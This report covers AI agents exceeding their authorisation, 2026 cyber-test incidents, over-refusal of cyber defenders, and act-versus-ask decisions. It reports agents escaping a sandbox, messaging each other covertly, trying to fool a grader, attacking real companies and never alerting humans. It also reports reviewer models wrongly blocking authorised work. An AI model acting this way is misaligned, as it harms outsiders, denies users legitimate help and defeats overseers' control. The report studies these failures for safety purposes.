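*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how precisely a user described a routine maintenance task, such as deleting an old branch of code. When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Vague descriptions of the target, such as "the old one", were the main cause of mistakes about what to change. The agents were barely less willing to act when there were signs that an error would affect shared or live systems.

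An agent can also start with clear limits and lose them. During a long task, the software around a model often replaces the earlier conversation with a summary to save space. A summary may keep the goal and progress but leave out what the agent must not do. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested this at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, with five models and six kinds of workplace task:

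| Limits in the agent's working text | Forbidden action available | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | No | 0% |
| Kept | Yes | 9.3% |
| Left out | No | 0% |
| Left out | Yes | 55% |

The two zeros are unsurprising, since agents can't take an action that isn't available. The important result is the difference between 9.3% and 55%. In ten further kinds of task, restoring the limits reduced the violation rate from 62% to zero. On four of those tasks, the rate was 87% with a summary that omitted the limits and zero with one that included them.

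An agent that has lost its instructions is arguably more misinformed than disobedient. The simple remedy is to keep the limits in every summary, but that wouldn't have prevented the violations in Kanchi's experiment, where each agent had a written assignment.

In Ying and colleagues' tests, urgency raised the overall violation rate only slightly, from 14.5% to 17.7%. Competition raised violations much more for Sonnet 4.5 in the release pipeline. This may be because a relative objective directly rewards the agent for someone else's failure, while a deadline only makes the agent's own work more urgent.

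### When agents should ask

AuthorizationBench records task completion separately from violations, and its results suggest that asking the user can reduce violations without stopping the work altogether. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, framework and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevented violations, because agents may ask more readily when the limits are easier to notice. Each question also takes some of the user's time.

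*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) counts both acting without permission and holding back needlessly. Ten models read 156 short scenarios and decided whether to carry out a proposed action, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Three computer-science students had answered the same questions. Individual models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most would have acted. The students were unanimous on only about half of the scenarios, so some of the models' apparent mistakes are reasonable disagreements.

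All ten models stopped to ask less often when they had tools and did the task themselves than when they judged the same scenarios, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, found a similar gap in simulated financial transactions. Two models followed every rule when they could only write text, but broke the rules in up to 85% of cases once they had tools. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for testing it with tools.

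Models that review other agents' actions tend to stop authorised work more often than they allow unsafe work. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) showed models a proposed workplace action with the evidence for and against it, and asked whether to proceed. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, the models wrongly stopped authorised work 28.1% of the time and wrongly allowed unsafe work 1.0% of the time. The figures depend on who decides what is safe, and wrongful stops rose to 41.1% when the majority opinion of three other raters replaced Serdar and Mertayak's own labels.

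One pair of scenarios shows how these reviewers went wrong. In the first, an agent was about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review had found unlawful, and all 30 reviewers correctly stopped it. In the second, an agent had a single debt notice to send, and 24 of the 30 reviewers stopped it even though signed checks confirmed the legal basis, the person's eligibility and due process.

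A company that uses a reviewer like this to restrain an overeager agent could delay much of its legitimate work. Kanchi's model-based check avoided this problem, but its job was simpler because it only had to look up who owned an incident. For the debt notice, the reviewer had to recognise that the evidence had already resolved an apparent risk.

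## Cyber agents that attacked systems outside their assignment

In the summer of 2026, agents taking hacking tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real companies and people, whereas Kanchi's agents sabotaged only simulated colleagues.

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack so that they know which safeguards it needs. They give the model a practice target and usually ask it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves it broke in. They also switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests, since these would hide what the model can do. The remaining limits are the prompt, which sets the assignment, and the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that is supposed to restrict what the model can reach.

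### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to obtain a secret string, called a flag, by building a working attack that uses the flaw. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigated afterwards and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had been told they would fail if they got the flag any other way.

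The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software from a shared store on OpenAI's internal network, where they could see traces of one another's downloads. Some began leaving messages there, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Agents also found previously unknown flaws in the store that let them reach the internet, where they obtained login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

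About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board. METR found that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber filters off.

### Why the agents wanted to get in

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because not every flaw can be turned into a working attack. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so they came up about 47 times as often per task as the others.

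Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They thought a calculated flag would be rejected, because the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts to check how they got it. They set out to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they hoped to find its code or records of earlier test runs at Hugging Face. METR understands that OpenAI never ran this check. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the calculated flag, without anything from Hugging Face.

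METR had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as looking for solutions or records of other runs, and 21 as helping other agents. About 60% were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

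An agent with an impossible task would also fail whether it gave up or the scorer caught it cheating, so any method with some chance of a pass was better than stopping. A designer could change this by giving credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, or by penalising an out-of-scope attack more than an honest failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a pass is worth 1 and the penalty for a detected attack is also 1. If an attack has a 2% chance of producing a pass, it stops being worthwhile once a monitor catches more than 2% of attacks. If a more capable agent has a 50% chance, the monitor has to catch more than half.

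The agents' own scores don't fully explain their behavior. Some agents ended their runs early, or risked crashing them, to gather information that could help only other agents. METR describes agents recruiting volunteers for these experiments, often agents that thought they had already ruined their own chances by seeing the calculated flag.

OpenAI traces both habits to training. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and some learned to improvise other channels when they didn't have it. It had also rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the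 research model. The rewards that encouraged the attack therefore came largely from tasks the agents did before they saw ExploitGym.

Most of the agents understood their assignment. One wrote in its reasoning that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Ethical objections rarely stopped the agents, though one declined to take part and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would have meant manipulating a real person. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found at most six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did.

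METR's counts are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential details from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

### What OpenAI missed and what it changed

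Since May, agents had been leaving messages in the store and using it to reach the internet during training. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, but the on-call team advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the store. OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator access to it. The company rebuilt the store, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

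OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym, shut down the research model, stopped training models derived from it, and removed the shared store from the research sandboxes. High-risk agents now have to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. The only internet access they can get is a cached service that some tasks need.

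OpenAI is also extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company is also adding models to training that score behaviour and discourage unsafe actions, so training should stop rewarding the kind of success that the agent with the timestamp had.

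### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models used an internet connection that was already open and did not escape from a sandbox.

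The prompt told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it didn't limit where the model could look for the flag. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, had left the machines connected. The models differed most in how they responded to signs that a target was real:

| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
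|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
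| An internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 had plenty of reason to doubt that it was in a simulation. It needed an email account to publish the package, so it first tried to get a phone number and the money to pay for one. Early in its reasoning, it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that system to go further into the company's systems. Anthropic says the model's behaviour fell short regardless of what it believed about its surroundings.

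Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began the review. It plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and check outside suppliers more rigorously. It thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that doesn't show how often Claude attacks a real system when it comes across one. Anthropic would also need to count the runs in which a model found a real system and left it alone.

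### A harmful reward or a badly stated assignment

Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The main facts support this contrast. OpenAI's agents generally knew that Hugging Face was out of scope and attacked it because they expected the attack to help them pass. Anthropic's models were assigned to attack whatever held the flag and were falsely told that nothing they could reach was real.

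A correct description of the network might have prevented Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI's agents already had the relevant information, so OpenAI instead had to stop rewarding such behaviour in training and build a sandbox that would contain agents even when they tried to get out.

But neither explanation is complete. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, so the false statement in its prompt can't be the whole cause. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

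Instructions may also have mattered more at OpenAI than the agents' awareness suggests. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and system prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Both encourage a model to stay within bounds. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks the models still solved under those conditions, so the drop could partly reflect models giving up early.

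Anthropic's newest model behaved best of the three, since it stopped without being told to. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. Stopping can also be a mistake, because realistic practice targets often look like real companies. A model that treated every convincing target as real would abandon legitimate tests, and its developer would underestimate how well it could hack.

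### The UK institute's live internet test

AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, had the same problem at the end of July. Its agents' task was to break into a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off some of their safeguards.

OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models, says the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope. The prompt didn't explain what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet, which AISI identifies as a possible contributing cause.

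In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code, according to Dunton (2026) in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The attempts failed, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) knows of no real harm, according to its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*.

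AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July. It ended the tests and quarantined the environment, Pinsent Masons reports. The three organisations had set up their tests quite differently:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What the prompt said about limits | Use only the specified flaw | This is a simulation with no internet access | Certain networks are in scope and certain systems are not |
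| What the prompt left out | Not established | Where the model could look for the flag | How agents could use the internet |

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These totals don't show which model is more likely to overstep, because they depend on how many runs each model had, and a persistent model can take several actions in one run. In earlier AISI tests, GPT-5.6 Sol took out-of-scope or prohibited actions in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Every model AISI tested did so at least occasionally.

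### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time in a full simulation. With its cyber filters off, Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack against targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in September 2026. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people install. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that the independent tests described in OpenAI's safety report on Astra also included fake identities.

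Astra had done better than Sol in a scope test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident. A model could have learned to behave well in that situation without learning to respect limits in others.

Astra's higher rate in AISI's test could also reflect greater skill, because the figures count completed attacks. If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, but Astra succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%, they would complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs despite being equally inclined to attack. A count of attempts would help to separate skill from inclination.

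Chance is a less likely explanation. The two percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If those were the counts, a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

### What the rates say about deployment

AISI measured the 29.2% rate by giving Astra a hacking task and switching off filters that customers can't switch off. Most users ask for something else, and an agent that is fixing a spreadsheet has far less reason to attack anyone, so the rate isn't an estimate of how often Astra will attack outsiders during customers' tasks.

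The ordinary safeguards could lower the rate a lot. If they reduced it a hundredfold, as OpenAI measured in a different test, Astra would still complete such an attack in about 0.3% of runs comparable to AISI's, or about 30 in 10,000. Because the tests differ, the reduction in AISI's test may be much smaller or larger.

The simulation also makes the result harder to interpret. An agent that recognises a simulation may attack because it expects no real harm. Two of Anthropic's models attacked real systems for this reason, having mistaken them for simulated ones. But similar behaviour has occurred outside simulations, at least with other models. In AISI's July incident, agents used fake identities to try to plant code in a real project.

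The sample is also small. Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, but if the runs were independent trials, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The rate would also change with the mix of models and challenges.

The tests are more informative about developers' own laboratories, where staff regularly run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran under these conditions. In such internal research, a high rate is a direct reason to strengthen the sandbox before the next test.

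### Pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Both companies interrupted training as well as testing. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes a temporary halt in training at Anthropic. Anthropic's own August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a narrower pause of several weeks, limited to its higher-risk training environments. In *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release.

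Despite the new precautions, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models.

OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, according to Reuters. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. GPT-6 Astra had never overstepped in OpenAI's own scope test, so a good result for one model evidently doesn't guarantee the same for its successor.

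Shelving a model prevents any harm it could do in customers' hands, but also all the legitimate work it could do for them. The stricter test environments also hinder legitimate work, though on a smaller scale. OpenAI had provided the software store and limited web access because some research needed them, and researchers now need case-by-case approval for live internet access. The published results measure harmful offence in some detail but hardly measure passivity, since OpenAI's technical report gives no figure for how much work the restrictions have delayed or how often the new monitors stop an agent that has done nothing wrong.

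During METR's investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber filters hindered staff who were using the model to analyse the attack. OpenAI gave them access without the filters, which METR calls crucial to its work.

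## Refusals and tiered access for cyber defenders

The filters that hindered METR's staff screen requests by content, and in cybersecurity a defender's request often has the same content as an attacker's. A company that has just fixed a flaw needs a working attack to test the fix. An analyst cleaning an infected machine has to ask how the malware survives a restart, as would someone writing malware. The requests differ in who owns the machine and who gave permission, which a model usually can't check, so it must either refuse the defender or risk contributing to an attack.

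### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused requests from known defenders. Its 2,390 prompts came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems while professionals attack them. Of the three 2024 models studied, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

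| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With an attack term such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without one | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| With the statement of authorisation removed | 13.7% |

The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means changing a machine's settings to make it harder to break into. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis and 18.9% of those about incident response. They refused none about reading logs, a task that rarely requires terms that attackers use.

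Attack terms explain only a small part of the refusals. Judging by the published rates, 36 of the 291 refusals came from the 118 prompts that contained such a term, and the other 255 came from prompts that didn't. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict refusals. One that used a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 83% of the time. One that used only the attack terms and statements of authorisation did so 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models seem to have refused prompts that resembled harmful ones overall, whether or not they contained a particular word.

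Models refused more often when students stated that they were authorised. This may be because students mentioned their authority mostly when asking for something sensitive, and not because of the statement itself. The rewriting test addresses this possibility, because the tasks stayed the same and the refusal rate still fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, the researchers describe rewriting prompts that the models had already refused, and they don't report resubmitting those prompts unchanged. Some of the fall may therefore be due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on another try.

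The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for prompts with both an attack term and a statement of authorisation, has even weaker support. It could come from five refusals in ten prompts. If the statement made no difference to prompts with attack terms, a rate at least that high would occur about 15% of the time.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of authority with attempts to trick them. Such a claim should make a model more suspicious only if attackers make it more often than defenders do. They may well do so, since only about one in twenty student prompts included such a claim. A model that relied on these frequencies would then penalise an honest defender for explaining the situation.

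The study used software to detect refusals by searching each answer for phrases such as "I can't help", and three researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The software flagged 50% of that sample as refusals, but the researchers counted only 35%. Their published agreement rate implies that the software wrongly flagged 35 of the 100 answers it counted as refusals and missed 5 refusals among the other 100. If the same error rates held for all 2,390 prompts, the overall refusal rate would still be about 12%, because the missed refusals would offset the false ones. But prompts with attack terms would be refused about twice as often as those without, rather than 2.7 times as often.

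Each conversation consisted of a single prompt and answer, so the study doesn't show how often a student got help by rewording the request. A person can reword a refused request, but an automated defender may stop. Campbell and colleagues warn that it might also report the task as complete and leave the system exposed, though they didn't test agents. They also describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result, so it's unclear whether the refusals lowered any team's score.

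### Over-refusal in 2026

Newer models still refuse many defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many had met high refusal rates across the leading models. When OpenAI announced limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, it warned that the model's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

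OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and refuses fewer harmless ones. The comparison covers sensitive topics in general, so it may not hold for cyber defence. OpenAI also ran the comparison without the production filters, which can block requests that the model would have answered.

OpenAI can also make Astra refuse more kinds of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as high risk. This doesn't affect other users, but a defender flagged by mistake will face more refusals.

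### Checking the user instead of the wording

The main alternative to judging each request by its wording is to check who is asking. A company can offer the public a restricted model and give approved users one that refuses less often. OpenAI started such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It checked individuals' identities automatically and worked with a limited set of organisations on more permissive models.

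OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the models responded at different levels of access. A user asked for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote and documented the attack but refused to run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialists, ran it.

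In August, OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers of a programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general-purpose model without the usual cyber filters. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained for security work, including finding new flaws and testing whether attackers could use them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each combination completed a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine:

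| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol still refused them. OpenAI had to train a different model to reduce refusals substantially. Blue may still be useful, since the test covers the most sensitive work and OpenAI recommends Blue for more routine tasks such as malware analysis and code review.

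The completion rate also doesn't measure over-refusal, because a model that helped every user with every request would score 100%. In one of OpenAI's published examples, the user asks for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Such a tool would be very useful to a thief, so the figure is reassuring only if the checks on users work.

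OpenAI released Astra in a similar way. It first gave the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers and planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue later. The testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, and gave it to selected Daybreak Red customers. Anthropic's Glasswing programme likewise gives vetted users access to abilities that its public models might block, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

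### The case for tiers

Tiered access lets a company help defenders it would otherwise have to refuse along with the attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 950 defenders and 50 attackers ask for the same attack code. Helping a defender does 1 unit of good, and helping an attacker does 50 units of harm. The company's identity check approves 600 of the defenders and 3 of the attackers.

| Policy | Defenders helped | Attackers helped | Net value |
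|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Help everyone | 950 | 50 | −1,550 |
| Help only approved users | 600 | 3 | 450 |

When requests are identical, a filter that uses only their wording is limited to the first two policies. The identity check adds information that the prompt doesn't contain.

The example also gives a reason for having more than one tier. If a more capable model raises the harm done by each attacker from 50 to 250, helping the same approved users has a net value of 600 − 750 = −150. The company then needs a stricter check for that model but can keep the old check for the weaker one.

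Approved users have found serious software flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how Poland's national cyber response team used the company's models to help find six flaws in one manufacturer's router software. The manufacturer released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. Two European Union cyber bodies reviewed 27 software projects with models from OpenAI and others, and the software's maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. These results show that defenders can put the models to good use, but nobody repeated the work with a public model, so it is unclear how much the extra access contributed.

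### Who is left out

In the invented example, 350 legitimate defenders fail the check or never apply, and they are no better off than if the company had refused everyone. They might be students, volunteers who maintain free software, or staff at a small water company. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports a total of 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in early September. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support for defenders with few resources, including water and electricity suppliers, local governments and small banks. The commitment consists of credits, access and training, not cash, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. OpenAI has also said it will approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue.

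Strict entry rules can exclude people who would have done useful work. A programme open only to large security companies, for example, would have excluded Max Justicz, the chief technology officer of a robotics startup, who looks for security flaws as a hobby. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* reports that he used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue to find a flaw that could have let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a common operating system. The search took two hours, and the software's maintainers then fixed the flaw.

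But Justicz told Fernholz he had joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence, and a determined attacker could probably submit somebody else's. The easy check let in a helpful amateur, but it also weakens the argument for giving approved users more dangerous tools. OpenAI addresses this by reserving those tools for Red, but Justicz thought the company had also recently made Blue worse at finding flaws. If he is right, users who had already passed the check lost some of the benefit.

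Some security professionals also object that attackers don't need approval because they can download an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can run and alter, and remove its safeguards. Restrictions on the public model then fall mainly on defenders who follow the rules. The strength of this objection depends on how far open models lag behind. Refusing an attacker prevents very little harm if open models can already do the job, but it could give defenders time to repair a flaw that only the restricted model can find. In its argument for Daybreak, OpenAI assumes that defenders have such a period and that it is getting shorter.

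### When an approved account is misused

Attackers have a reason to steal approved accounts. In the invented example, if a thief steals one and makes ten harmful requests, the model fulfils 13 requests from attackers instead of 3. The tier's net value falls from 450 to 600 − 650 = −50, so after a single theft the tier causes more harm than benefit.

Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required all users with individual Daybreak accounts to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. International Business Times reports that requests sent to GPT-6 Cyber directly from customers' software must by default come from approved networks.

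These measures don't help when the approved person is the attacker, or when an employer's authorisation covers less than the employee asks for. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to find weaknesses in their systems by attacking them, may have permission to attack one client but not another. Checking the tester's identity doesn't establish who owns the server named in the next prompt. OpenAI acknowledged this in May, writing that wider access would require more confidence about the target and the authorisation as well as the user.

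Its current approach combines legal declarations, monitoring and advice. It tells customers to specify which systems are in scope and to enforce those limits with permission settings. Like the fixed rule in Kanchi's experiments, those settings depend on an accurate record of what the agent may access. Monitoring can catch some of what they miss, but may do so too late if the attack takes only minutes.

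Training a model to refuse less makes it more important that the model stays within its assignment. Results so far suggest that a model can do both. In a test based on ExploitGym that tempts a model to attack an out-of-scope service, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked it in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to International Business Times. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Cyber never did so when it also received the safety instructions used in deployment. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, and Astra, which did well in a similar test, did not do well in the UK institute's simulation.

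### When to act and when to ask

A model that has doubts about a request doesn't have to choose between helping and refusing. It can ask a person. Suppose the agent has probability $p$ of being right, a mistake costs $c_w$, and asking costs $c_\ell$, mostly in somebody's time. If a correct action costs nothing, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_w$. The agent should therefore act when

$$(1-p)\,c_w < c_\ell, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

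If the penalty is 4 for a mistake and 1 for asking, the agent should act when it is more than 75% sure. Asking is better at 70%, where acting has an expected penalty of 1.2, but acting is better at 80%, where its expected penalty falls to 0.8. When the penalty for a mistake is 50 times the penalty for asking, the threshold rises to 98%.

The rule assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss from asking in the first example is $1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.4$, and the threshold drops from 75% to 65%. The rule also assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that overestimates its chance of being right by 15 percentage points will act even when its true chance is just over 60%, where the expected loss from acting is almost 1.6.

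In *Act or Escalate?*, DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight language models make predictions and then choose whether to act on each one or pass the case to a person. The cases came from records of real human decisions and covered hotel cancellations, loan approvals, abusive comments and people's taste in films, though one model skipped the film task. Each case came with a hint and a figure for how reliable the hint was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a high credit score.

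DiSorbo and Ju then estimated how reliable the hint had to be for each model to act half the time. The last column below gives the cost ratio that each threshold implies under the rule above.

| Model | Threshold for acting | Implied cost of a mistake, if asking costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
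| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite cost |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would pass on more than half of its cases even if the hint were certain to be right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the researchers hadn't yet told the models how heavily mistakes would count. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a much less cautious agent without changing its instructions. Model size didn't consistently predict caution, since the larger model was more cautious in the Qwen family but less cautious in the GPT-5 family.

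The models' confidence was unreliable too. DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints and inferred each model's confidence from how often it asked. In 66% of model and case-type combinations, the model acted as though it was more accurate than it was. GPT-5-mini's average confidence (80%) was close to its average accuracy (78%) only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one type of loan case and overestimated it by 27 points on one type of comment.

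### Correcting the threshold

DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a mistake was four times as bad as asking, and counted how often the models' choices matched the 75% rule.

| Instructions and reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

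Qwen improved only with both changes, because it barely used the costs without extra reasoning and had no incentive to ask more often if the costs weren't given. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because its reasoning can't be switched off completely.

Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen further on worked answers showing how to read the reliability from the hint, multiply the chance of error by its cost, and compare the result with the cost of asking. Qwen then chose correctly in almost every test, including on the film task, which it hadn't seen in training. Its only error came when the two costs were exactly equal.

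This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the hint gave the model its own accuracy rate, which is the hardest number to estimate. An agent deciding whether a server is infected seldom has a reliable figure for this. When DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints, the trained model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%. Fine-tuning taught it to apply the rule, but it still needed an accurate estimate of its own chance of error.

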